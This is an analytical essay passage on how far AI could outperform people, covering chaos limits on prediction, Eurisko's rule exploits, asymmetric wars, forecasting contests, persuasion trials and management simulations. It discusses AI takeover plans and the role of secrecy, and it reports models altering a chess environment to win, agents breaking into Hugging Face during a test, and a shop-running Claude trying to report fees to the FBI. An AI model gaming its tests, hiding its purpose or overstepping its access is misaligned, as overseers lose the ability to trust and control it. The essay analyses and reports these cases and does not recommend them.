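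The superforecasters gained more from consistent judgement than from unusual insight into the news, which counts against the view that knowing more always beats thinking better. But almost everyone in the tournament had access to the same public sources, so the study doesn't measure the value of private information. A forecaster with a leaked cabinet memo could have beaten all of them on one question. The model's "information" also depends on how well people interpret what they read, so it partly measures thinking.

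A machine may be able to remove noise more easily than people can, since it can answer a question many times and average the results. But people can average their forecasts too. In a follow-up paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simply averaging people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. An AI that beats a typical forecaster mainly because it is less noisy may therefore have little or no edge over the average of fifty forecasters.

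### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles every period T, an initial error of e becomes e × 2^(t/T) after time t. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit L, which takes T × log₂(L/e). Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by T × log₂ 1,000, or about 10 T. If T is one day, that is ten more days. The same logarithm is why a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more cities, but here a faster computer wouldn't help because the obstacle is measurement.

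Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue from this that some tasks have a low ceiling even for an unlimited intelligence. Weather simulations work well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate. Better instruments can't extend the forecast range indefinitely, because quantum physics sets a minimum uncertainty for any measurement and chaos eventually magnifies even that.

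Prediction reaches its limit much sooner in pinball. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Someone who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A million times more precision therefore adds only nine, though a player who had it would easily beat one who could predict only three. A more realistic tenfold improvement adds one or two.

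Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted even when its exact course can't. A casino makes a reliable profit from roulette without knowing where the ball will land. An AI running a fraud likewise wouldn't need to know which of a million people would fall for it. But in more complicated systems, the statistics may also change unpredictably.

The two also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely over the long term. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the point to stories in which a confined AI gets someone to speak in a slightly different tone of voice, starting a chain of events that only the AI foresaw. Chaos is a good reason to dismiss those stories, but a much weaker reason to dismiss ordinary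 persuasion, which people manage without predicting anyone's exact behaviour.

### Long-term plans

Barak and Edelman extend the argument from weather to companies and countries. They claim that processing information helps less the further ahead one forecasts. Simple rules are enough for some questions, and skill helps with harder ones, but far enough ahead even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to have a much larger advantage in engineering than in running a company.

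Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Future doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but future chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above and future members of parliament 0.7. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent.

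This evidence is rather weak. Medical schools select students by examination, while boards and voters also care about experience, connections and charm, so the scores don't show how much a leader would gain from being more intelligent. In the same data, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, starting at 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees, which is consistent with intelligence mattering more in bigger jobs.

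The forecasting tournament gives a more direct test. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead. Satopää and colleagues likewise found larger differences between stronger and weaker groups 60 days before an outcome than just before it. So over these periods, skill remained an advantage when people forecast further ahead. Barak and Edelman can reply that this is the middle range where they expect skill to help, and that a plan to take over a country might need years. The tournament can't show whether skill still helps that far ahead. Sotala replies more generally that although prediction has limits, nobody has shown that people are close to them.

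Barak and Edelman have a better argument, which is that an AI would struggle to learn long-term strategy. If each step of a plan has a 5 per cent chance of reaching a dead end, only about 0.6 per cent of attempts will get through 100 steps, so a system that learns from final results will rarely have a success to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can return a company to an earlier state. This is a real obstacle to training an AI, although human leaders have the same problem and complete only a handful of long-term plans in a career.

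### When thinking runs out of data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more general argument about prediction. His ideal reasoner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis H before seeing any evidence, and updates it on data D with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

An AI could improve its predictions in four ways. It could calculate the update more accurately, but only until the calculation was perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is by definition whatever it didn't learn from data. Only the fourth way, getting better data, has no upper bound, and it requires contact with the world. Benthall concludes that an AI can't explosively increase its predictive power just by rewriting itself, though he doesn't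 consider the argument decisive.

Benthall is right that thinking without new data must eventually stop helping, but his model doesn't show how soon. Exact Bayesian updating is far beyond any person or computer on most realistic problems, which leaves a lot of room for better approximations. AlphaFold 2, for example, gained its advantage from data that biologists had already collected. His point about priors is also too strict in practice. A machine can learn in one field which kinds of explanation tend to work and start with that knowledge in the next.

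An agent can also correct errors as it acts, instead of predicting everything in advance. Drivers stay on the road this way without predicting every gust of wind. Suppose an agent steers a chaotic system in which errors double over each interval T, and it must do so for 100 T. If it plans everything at the start, it has to know the starting conditions about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, times more precisely than it needs to know the result. If it instead measures and corrects every T, each error doubles only once between corrections, and a hundred measurements of ordinary precision are enough.

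An AI can also avoid depending on what it can't foresee. A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests asking an AI for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another, replying to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, observes that control usually means staying out of situations where only a genius could do well. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that an AI could therefore outsmart humanity despite the limits that chaos sets. These replies count against the claim that an AI needs perfect foresight, but control takes resources. A farmer with irrigation depends less on rain forecasts, but irrigation takes land, pumps and water. An AI that hasn't yet gained power may lack the equivalent.

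Experiments raise a similar difficulty because they take physical time. If a researcher spends one day planning each experiment and six days waiting for cells to grow, a machine that plans a thousand times faster still needs about six days for each one. It could run many experiments at once, but it would need more laboratories.

Choosing better experiments can save much more time than planning them faster. Suppose that one of 1,000 parts in a machine is faulty, and that each test takes a week. Testing the parts one at a time takes almost ten years on average. If a single test can show whether a fault lies in a whole group of parts, halving the group each time finds it in ten weeks. Two rivals with identical laboratories could therefore learn at very different speeds. The time saved depends on such a test existing, and better choices help less when the experiment is a slow clinical trial with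 only one possible design.

Sceptics also argue that the people and organisations already in charge often control access to information. Hospitals have the patients, manufacturers have the production lines, and governments have the tax records and satellites. An AI that has to hide its purpose may struggle to get permission for an informative experiment. But others can gain access, as the Japanese navy's enemies did when they learned its secrets from its radio messages, and a company that wants useful work from an AI has a reason to show it company files. Benthall thought that people worried about AI should pay more attention to policy on who can obtain and store data.

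## Cases of winning by changing the game

A proof that a task is intractable doesn't stop a rival who can win without doing it. titotal's post on band gaps started an argument about how much this matters. The post discusses a five-step plan that Yudkowsky had put forward as a minimum example of how an AI might defeat humanity. titotal estimated a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one step was too hard to get right within a few tries and with almost no experiments, which would be enough to make the whole plan fail.

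A commenter replied that such a result holds only within some model of the situation, and that an opponent smarter than the modeller will look for something the model leaves out. The two also disagreed about a simpler example, in which an AI chats with an employee for a week and then has one try at guessing their password. If the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and the cat never came up, the AI can't work it out however long it thinks. The commenter answered that a real AI wouldn't have to rely on the chat alone. Another reader had guessed passwords on the first try in two of about ten attempts, but admitted to trying only when there was some reason to expect success.

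titotal accepted that there were smarter ways to get the password, but rejected the general principle. Suppose someone claims that a newly started AI could kill everyone on Earth within a minute, and a physicist proves that the suggested method can't work. If the answer is that such a clever AI would find another method, no proof could ever count against the claim. titotal therefore wants people who believe in a workable plan to produce one.

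As a rule for forecasting, this demand seems fair to me, because saying "it would think of something" is not evidence that there is something to think of. But anyone who relies on the plan's failure for safety is making a claim about every possible plan, and titotal examined only one. He thinks the failure is evidence about other plans too, because Yudkowsky had two decades to come up with his example. The commenter pointed out that this only makes it possible that all such plans fail, and falls far short of showing that they do.

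The number of alternative plans matters less than whether they share a step. If a plan needs five steps, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being feasible, the whole plan has about a 3 per cent chance of being feasible. With 22 such plans that share no steps, the chance that at least one is feasible is about 50 per cent, and it rises as more plans are added. If all the plans depend on the same step, the chance can never exceed 50 per cent. Secrecy is titotal's best candidate for a shared step. An AI that can't calculate an answer has to experiment, which gives people a chance to notice. Switching to another plan may not remove the need for secrecy.

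None of this shows how often clever players do find a way round. For that we need cases.

### Eurisko's fleets

In 1981 and 1982 Eurisko, a computer program written by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, won the American championship of Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game from the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships and makes about 50 design choices for each ship, such as the thickness of its armour. *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by Lenat, gives the fullest account.

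Eurisko started from a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that a fleet of roughly this kind was the best possible, and most human entrants brought one. The program made random changes to its fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules that guided the next changes. It simulated about 10,000 battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

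Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and thickly armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of a big gun. In the first exchange of fire in a typical tournament battle, it lost fifteen ships and sank five, but its losses were only 16 per cent of its fleet, compared with 25 per cent for the opponent. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

Other parts of the design exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101 people, so after the first hit a ship still had enough crew to fight as before.

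The program also found a tiny, unarmed ship that was too agile for any normal enemy to hit. In the 1981 final, Lenat told his opponent that he would respond to losing by leaving only that ship at the front, withdrawing the others for repairs, and then restarting the battle, as many times as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered without fighting.

Eurisko broke no rules. It built its fleet around the rules as written, which didn't quite match the simulation of naval warfare that the designers had intended. Most players built fleets that would make sense in a real war. Eurisko's approach goes further than the binary rule for nim, which finds good moves in a game that everybody already understands the same way.

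### How much of the victory was Eurisko's

Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He typed in 146 concepts from the game, and after each overnight run he deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. But neither he nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before the tournament.

Nearly all of this rests on Lenat's word. Outsiders had no copy of the program until November 2023, when enthusiasts found the code in a Stanford archive after his death, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. One of them has since run it with almost no changes. This shows that the program was real, but not which ideas in 1981 came from Lenat and which came from the program.

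Human players were also finding some of the same loopholes. Lenat reports that a similar but less extreme fleet came second. Housman (1982), who helped run the tournaments, notes in his draft *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* that the 1981 winners were generally "Rocks" rather than the sleek warships many had expected. He also complains that players were buying weapons just to exploit a damage rule, and using robot pilots to get round a limit on the number of pilots. Eurisko's lead over the best human players in finding loopholes was therefore probably smaller than its results suggest.

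### What the organisers did

Housman's draft proposed limiting the supply of missiles, giving every ship some chance of being hit, and banning repairs. These changes weren't aimed only at Eurisko, since some games had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result. According to Lenat, the organisers did ban repairs, and his companion paper *Nature of Heuristics II* adds that the unhittable ship was no longer legal in 1982.

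The new rules also had loopholes. Eurisko's second fleet was almost the reverse of the first, with very fast ships and no armour, and it won again. Some of what the program had learned still applied, in particular a rule that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. The first fleet, for example, had 96 of the 100 ships allowed.

About five months before the 1982 tournament, Lenat probably already knew what kind of rule changes to expect, since a copy of Housman's draft, dated 4 February, is among his computer files. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, which makes his second victory look like a quicker adaptation than it probably was.

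The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away. Changing the rules of combat hadn't stopped Eurisko, but the organisers also controlled whether there would be a tournament, which no fleet design could change.

Lenat thought Eurisko did well at Traveller because people had explored little of the game and their common sense misled them. He did not claim that the program had discovered anything about real naval warfare. In elementary mathematics, which people have explored for thousands of years, it found no powerful new rules of thumb. Lenat tried it in eight fields, and Johnson considered Traveller, the famous case, the most fruitful.

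Like the program trained to beat KataGo, Eurisko could practise freely and at no risk. It also had the complete rules of the game, which nobody has for an economy or a war.

### Containers and tiny antennas

Changing a problem is easiest for whoever controls its surroundings. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots that are worse than people at navigating. The owner can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that the robots no longer need to navigate well. This is harder for a newcomer to an industry, who usually has to change things that belong to other people.

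Malcom McLean, who owned an American trucking company, won in shipping by changing how cargo was loaded. In the 1950s dockers still loaded most cargo piece by piece, as sacks, barrels and crates. In April 1956 McLean sent 58 truck-sized metal boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Marc Levinson's history of the container, *The Box* (2006), puts the cost of loading loose cargo at $5.83 a ton, against about 16 cents on McLean's ship. A rival could not have come close to that saving even by planning the dockers' work perfectly, because McLean had removed most of the work.

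But he couldn't change the industry secretly or at once. Containers needed new cranes, ships and ports, agreements with the dockers' unions, and standard sizes. This took more than a decade, which gave other shipping lines time to follow him.

McLean later tried to change the terms of competition again. Expecting oil to stay expensive, he ordered a fleet of giant, slow, fuel-saving ships to circle the world. Oil became cheap, customers had little reason to accept slow ships, and his company went bankrupt in 1986, although he had started with far more money and experience than in 1956. Business histories contain many more stories like his 1956 success than like this failure, and nobody keeps a list of all the newcomers who tried to change an industry and failed. Success stories therefore show that the strategy can work, but not how often it does.

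Aereo, a television company that started in New York in 2012, relied on a loophole. American law let people watch broadcast television free through their own antennas, while cable companies had to pay to retransmit it. Aereo set up thousands of tiny antennas, assigned one to each customer who was watching, and sent the programme over the internet. It argued that each customer was using a personal antenna remotely. An appeals court accepted this argument in 2013, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that Aereo was too much like a cable company to escape the law. Aereo went bankrupt within five months.

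Traveller's organisers had to let Eurisko's crew trick stand until they could rewrite the rules, but judges can decide that something within the letter of a law still breaks it, even after a company has spent its investors' money on it. An AI that looked for loopholes in laws and contracts would face the same risk. It might do better in computer systems, which apply their rules exactly as written, including any mistakes.

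### When weak armies fight differently

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) uses a list of wars that includes failures as well as successes. It opens with the 1974 boxing match in which Muhammad Ali beat George Foreman. Foreman was expected to win within a few rounds, but Ali leaned back on the ropes, let Foreman exhaust himself punching, and knocked him out in the eighth.

Arreguín-Toft divides military strategies into direct ones, which attack the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which attack the enemy's will to keep fighting. When a conventional invasion meets a conventional defence, both sides are using a direct approach. If the defenders turn to guerrilla warfare, the approaches are opposite. He also classes a strong side's systematic violence against civilians as indirect, so when an army that uses it fights guerrillas, both sides are using an indirect approach.

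Arreguín-Toft (2005) tested the idea in a book on wars between very unequal opponents. A reading note from the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces his main result, which covers 1800 to 2003.

| Approaches of the two sides | Number of wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 151 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Opposite | 22 | 36.4% | 63.6% |

The weaker side won 14 of the 22 wars with opposite approaches. With so few wars, its underlying win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent, but even 43 per cent is well above 23 per cent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

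Fighting differently may not have caused the weaker sides' higher win rate. Guerrillas need places to hide and a population willing to help them. If weak armies chose guerrilla warfare mainly where they had both, some of their success was due to those conditions. The two sides' approaches differed in only 22 of 173 wars, which would be odd if any weak side could nearly triple its chances by fighting differently. Weaker sides also won 35 wars in which both sides used the same approach, so most of their victories didn't depend on this kind of change.

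The stronger side can also change its strategy. In Arreguín-Toft's theory, an army that responds to guerrillas with violence against civilians restores the match between the two sides' approaches and regains the advantage of its strength. This is an atrocious way to win a war, but it means a weaker side can't count on its opponent to keep fighting in a way that favors the weak.

The results also depend on when a war's outcome is judged. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's book contrasts the American victory in Afghanistan in 2002, after a few months, with the Soviet defeat there after a decade. The Taliban returned to power in 2021, so a war that once counted as a victory for the strong side now looks like a victory for the weak side. This fits the theory fairly well, since the Taliban had turned to guerrilla warfare.

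For the relative-advantage reply, the most important fact about these wars is that the weaker side had fewer soldiers and less money, and there is no reason to think it was more intelligent. In a conflict between people and AI, either side might change the game. An AI with few resources could avoid a direct contest, and so could people facing a stronger AI. But people might find it harder to win the way guerrillas usually do. According to the French Ministry of Defence note, a strong state often withdraws because a long and costly war becomes politically unbearable. An AI would have no voters and might not tire of fighting.

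### AI models that altered their tests

Eurisko once exploited its own records somewhat as it had exploited the rules of Traveller. Johnson describes a rule of thumb whose score kept rising, as if it were especially valuable, though it did nothing useful. The rule looked for the highest-scoring new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, tested whether modern AI models do similar things. They told the models to beat a strong chess program, which the models had almost no chance of doing by playing chess, and gave them access to the computer running the game. In the first published results, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to alter the game's environment in 37 per cent of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview won this way, in about 6 per cent of its games. The older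 kind of language model, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried it only after the researchers said that ordinary play wouldn't work.

The models were told to win, which they could reasonably have taken to allow more than chess moves. The low success rate also shows that these models were much better at having the idea than at carrying it out, although AI models have become far more capable since early 2025. Similar behaviour has also appeared outside laboratory puzzles. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored.

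Neither finding includes a comparison with people. A person who had to beat a chess program with the same access to the computer might well have thought of altering the game too, and a competent programmer would probably have succeeded more often than o1-preview did. The chess experiment is good evidence that AI models will sometimes look for a way round a task they can't do, but it doesn't show that they are better than people at finding one.

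## Trials of AI against people in open-ended tasks

A trial that sets people and AI the same task supplies the comparison that the chess-hacking experiment lacked, and it tests headroom directly.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI has very little room to outperform people in two important fields. The first is predicting geopolitical events such as elections, where they expect that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" people with training, above all when those people work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

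Their reason is that chance plays a large part in both fields, so nobody can avoid a good deal of error, and they think people are already close to the minimum. In their view, machines beat people easily at chess because people calculate slowly, but speed doesn't matter for most real-world tasks.

The prediction is more precise than most, but it has no deadline and doesn't quantify "meaningfully". Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poorly calibrated probabilities or limited patience. A tie would fit the prediction well, and a narrow AI lead wouldn't refute it.

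### Superforecasters from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. A computer generates about half of the questions by filling in templates from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many require judgement about one-off events.

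In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the observed one would occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. In early results on the computer-generated questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The Institute still considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

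This was a little earlier than the Institute had projected. Its trend line from October 2025 put parity at around November 2026, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare these forecasts with AI forecasts on later questions, and it concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment also cites earlier research in which teams beat individuals, which matters for the prediction because Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking particularly of teams.

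Another problem is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for market questions, so an entrant can match the market's score by repeating the price, without forecasting anything. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August with those prices and found that 442 did worse than the price. None did better by more than chance could explain, given the number of entrants. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

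The best people, the best AI system and the market have forecast about equally well. This could mean that all three are near a ceiling on accuracy, or only that they have reached the level today's methods allow with public information. Good Judgment claims that its superforecasters consistently beat the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In September 2025 they put the probability of a cut at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the Financial Times dipped below 90. Even then the gain in accuracy was small, because a 92 per cent forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.006, compared with 0 for a forecast of 100 per cent.

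### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a more recent comparison each season. Its professional forecasters ("Pros") and many AI bots forecast the same unresolved questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus then compares the Pros as a team with a team of the best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome, and a score of zero is a tie.

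The scores in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The table's last column converts them into how much more probability the Pros typically gave to the true outcome.

| Season | Bot team's score | Pros' advantage in probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
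| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

If the Pros gave the true outcome a 70 per cent probability, the bots of mid-2025 would typically have given it about 57 per cent, and the bots of summer 2026 about 69.8 per cent. The Pros' remaining lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. For the spring season, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a small lead for either side but rules out a gap close to that of a year earlier.

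The best individual forecasters are still human. Wilson reports that Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten in Metaculus's individual ranking, even though there were only 10 Pros and the 274 bots had many chances for one of them to come first by luck. In the previous season, however, the Pros had taken nine of the top ten places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so their quality also varies enormously.

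An AI won a different contest, the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people finished third and fourth. No AI had won the seasonal cup before. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

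A high place in the cup also partly reflects how many questions an entrant answered. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in spring, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so most of the entrants it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the contest.

Developers of AI forecasters have also started to report profits on Kalshi, the exchange where all six models in the *Prediction Arena* trial lost money. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had gained 6 per cent on $100,000 since June, and that a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The developer's return averages more than 5 per cent a day, which requires repeatedly staking a large part of the account. We hear about this result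 because it went so well, so it is poor evidence of what a typical AI would earn.

The prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far. In Metaculus's live contests between teams, AI has matched trained people but not beaten them, though few of the questions are about elections or other geopolitical events. The tie is too recent to show that people were near the limit of forecasting accuracy. It will be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor if the bots stay level with the Pros for several more seasons while the underlying models keep improving, but if the bots keep gaining, the limit applied only to people.

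An AI that is only as accurate as people can still have an advantage, because it is much cheaper and faster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The same blog's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7 per cent after five minutes. An organisation that can afford good forecasts for minor decisions as well as major ones may do better than one that can afford them only for major ones.

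Planning, however, mostly needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the planner takes some action, and these contests don't measure those. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions in about late 2025, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Institute's experts expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. Nobody has comparable results for AI forecasts decades ahead, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

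### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

AI has a much clearer lead in persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

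The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They also had strong reasons to try hard, since they competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and for every conversation they earned a bonus that depended on how they did relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
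|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. By that method, their disadvantage before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The best individual persuader's estimated effect was 4 points below the AI's average.

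The AI's lead of four to eight points on a 100-point scale made it roughly one and a half to nearly three times as persuasive as its human opponents. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the AI's lead. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly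 tell which claims were false.

People's slowness matters a great deal in a text conversation, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it seldom matters outside tasks like chess. The AI seems to have argued no better than a good debater, sentence for sentence, but it fitted far more argument into the same 15 minutes.

However, the experiments restricted the human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs would have been faster, and such a file is surely one of the "simple automated tools" that the prediction allows. The debaters also worked alone. Text suits language models, so a human canvasser might do better on a doorstep, where the AI can't send five times as many words.

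In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by nearly 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

One conversation shows little about lasting influence. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI ahead by only 1.5 points. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that talked to the same people every week might sustain or increase the effect,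 but these experiments didn't test that. It would also have to get people to talk to it, and these participants were paid volunteers.

The prediction about persuasion, as worded, is still undecided because nobody in these trials had to act seriously against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. They would have even more reason to dismiss a test involving £1. Their objection is fair, since a person who gives away 21 pence may still refuse to hand over a password. But they based the prediction on the claim that human persuaders are already close to the limit, and that claim has turned out to be wrong for short text conversations about policy.

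### Car makers and vending machines

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that there are few real-world tasks in which AI can greatly outperform people, but they made no specific prediction about management. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have less of an advantage in running a company than in engineering. The trials so far are mostly simulations and include little data on human performance for comparison.

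Hamza Mudassir and colleagues published one of the larger comparisons in the Harvard Business Review in 2024. They had 344 people, a mix of students and senior bank executives, and OpenAI's GPT-4o play the chief executive of a car maker in a simulated American market. GPT-4o beat the best human players on nearly every measure, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students, because GPT-4o responded badly to sudden shocks such as the collapse in demand during the pandemic. The best executives also responded badly to these shocks.

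Vending-Bench, which the start-up Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, tests whether an AI can run a simulated vending machine for months. The AI starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. In the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the human baseline finished with $844. But that baseline was one person who played once, for five hours. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Its worst run was a different one, which ended with no sales and $476, less than the person made.

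A later version, Vending-Bench 2, gives a better idea of how much room models have to improve. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year with about $8,000, far more than any model had managed a few months before. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, assuming the player finds the most profitable products within two months and negotiates suppliers down to half price. That estimate comes from a calculation rather than a human player's results. A competent shopkeeper might earn $5,000 or $50,000 in this simulation. Without a human score, the results show how fast AI models are improving but not whether they have passed people.

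Real customers are harder for an AI to handle than simulated ones. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to staff who asked. An improved version later did better in the same office, but when the Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give its stock away.

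It is still unclear whether AI can outperform people at management. A useful trial would give experienced managers the same simulation and the same amount of time as the AI, with several attempts each. It would measure how often each side went bankrupt and how much it earned on average.

### Two unfinished research papers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over the development of new AI gradually, without a sudden moment at which it starts improving itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested how far this has gone. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question, and the researchers asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

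The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. This is consistent with a gradual takeover, in which AI does more and more of the work while people still do the most important parts.

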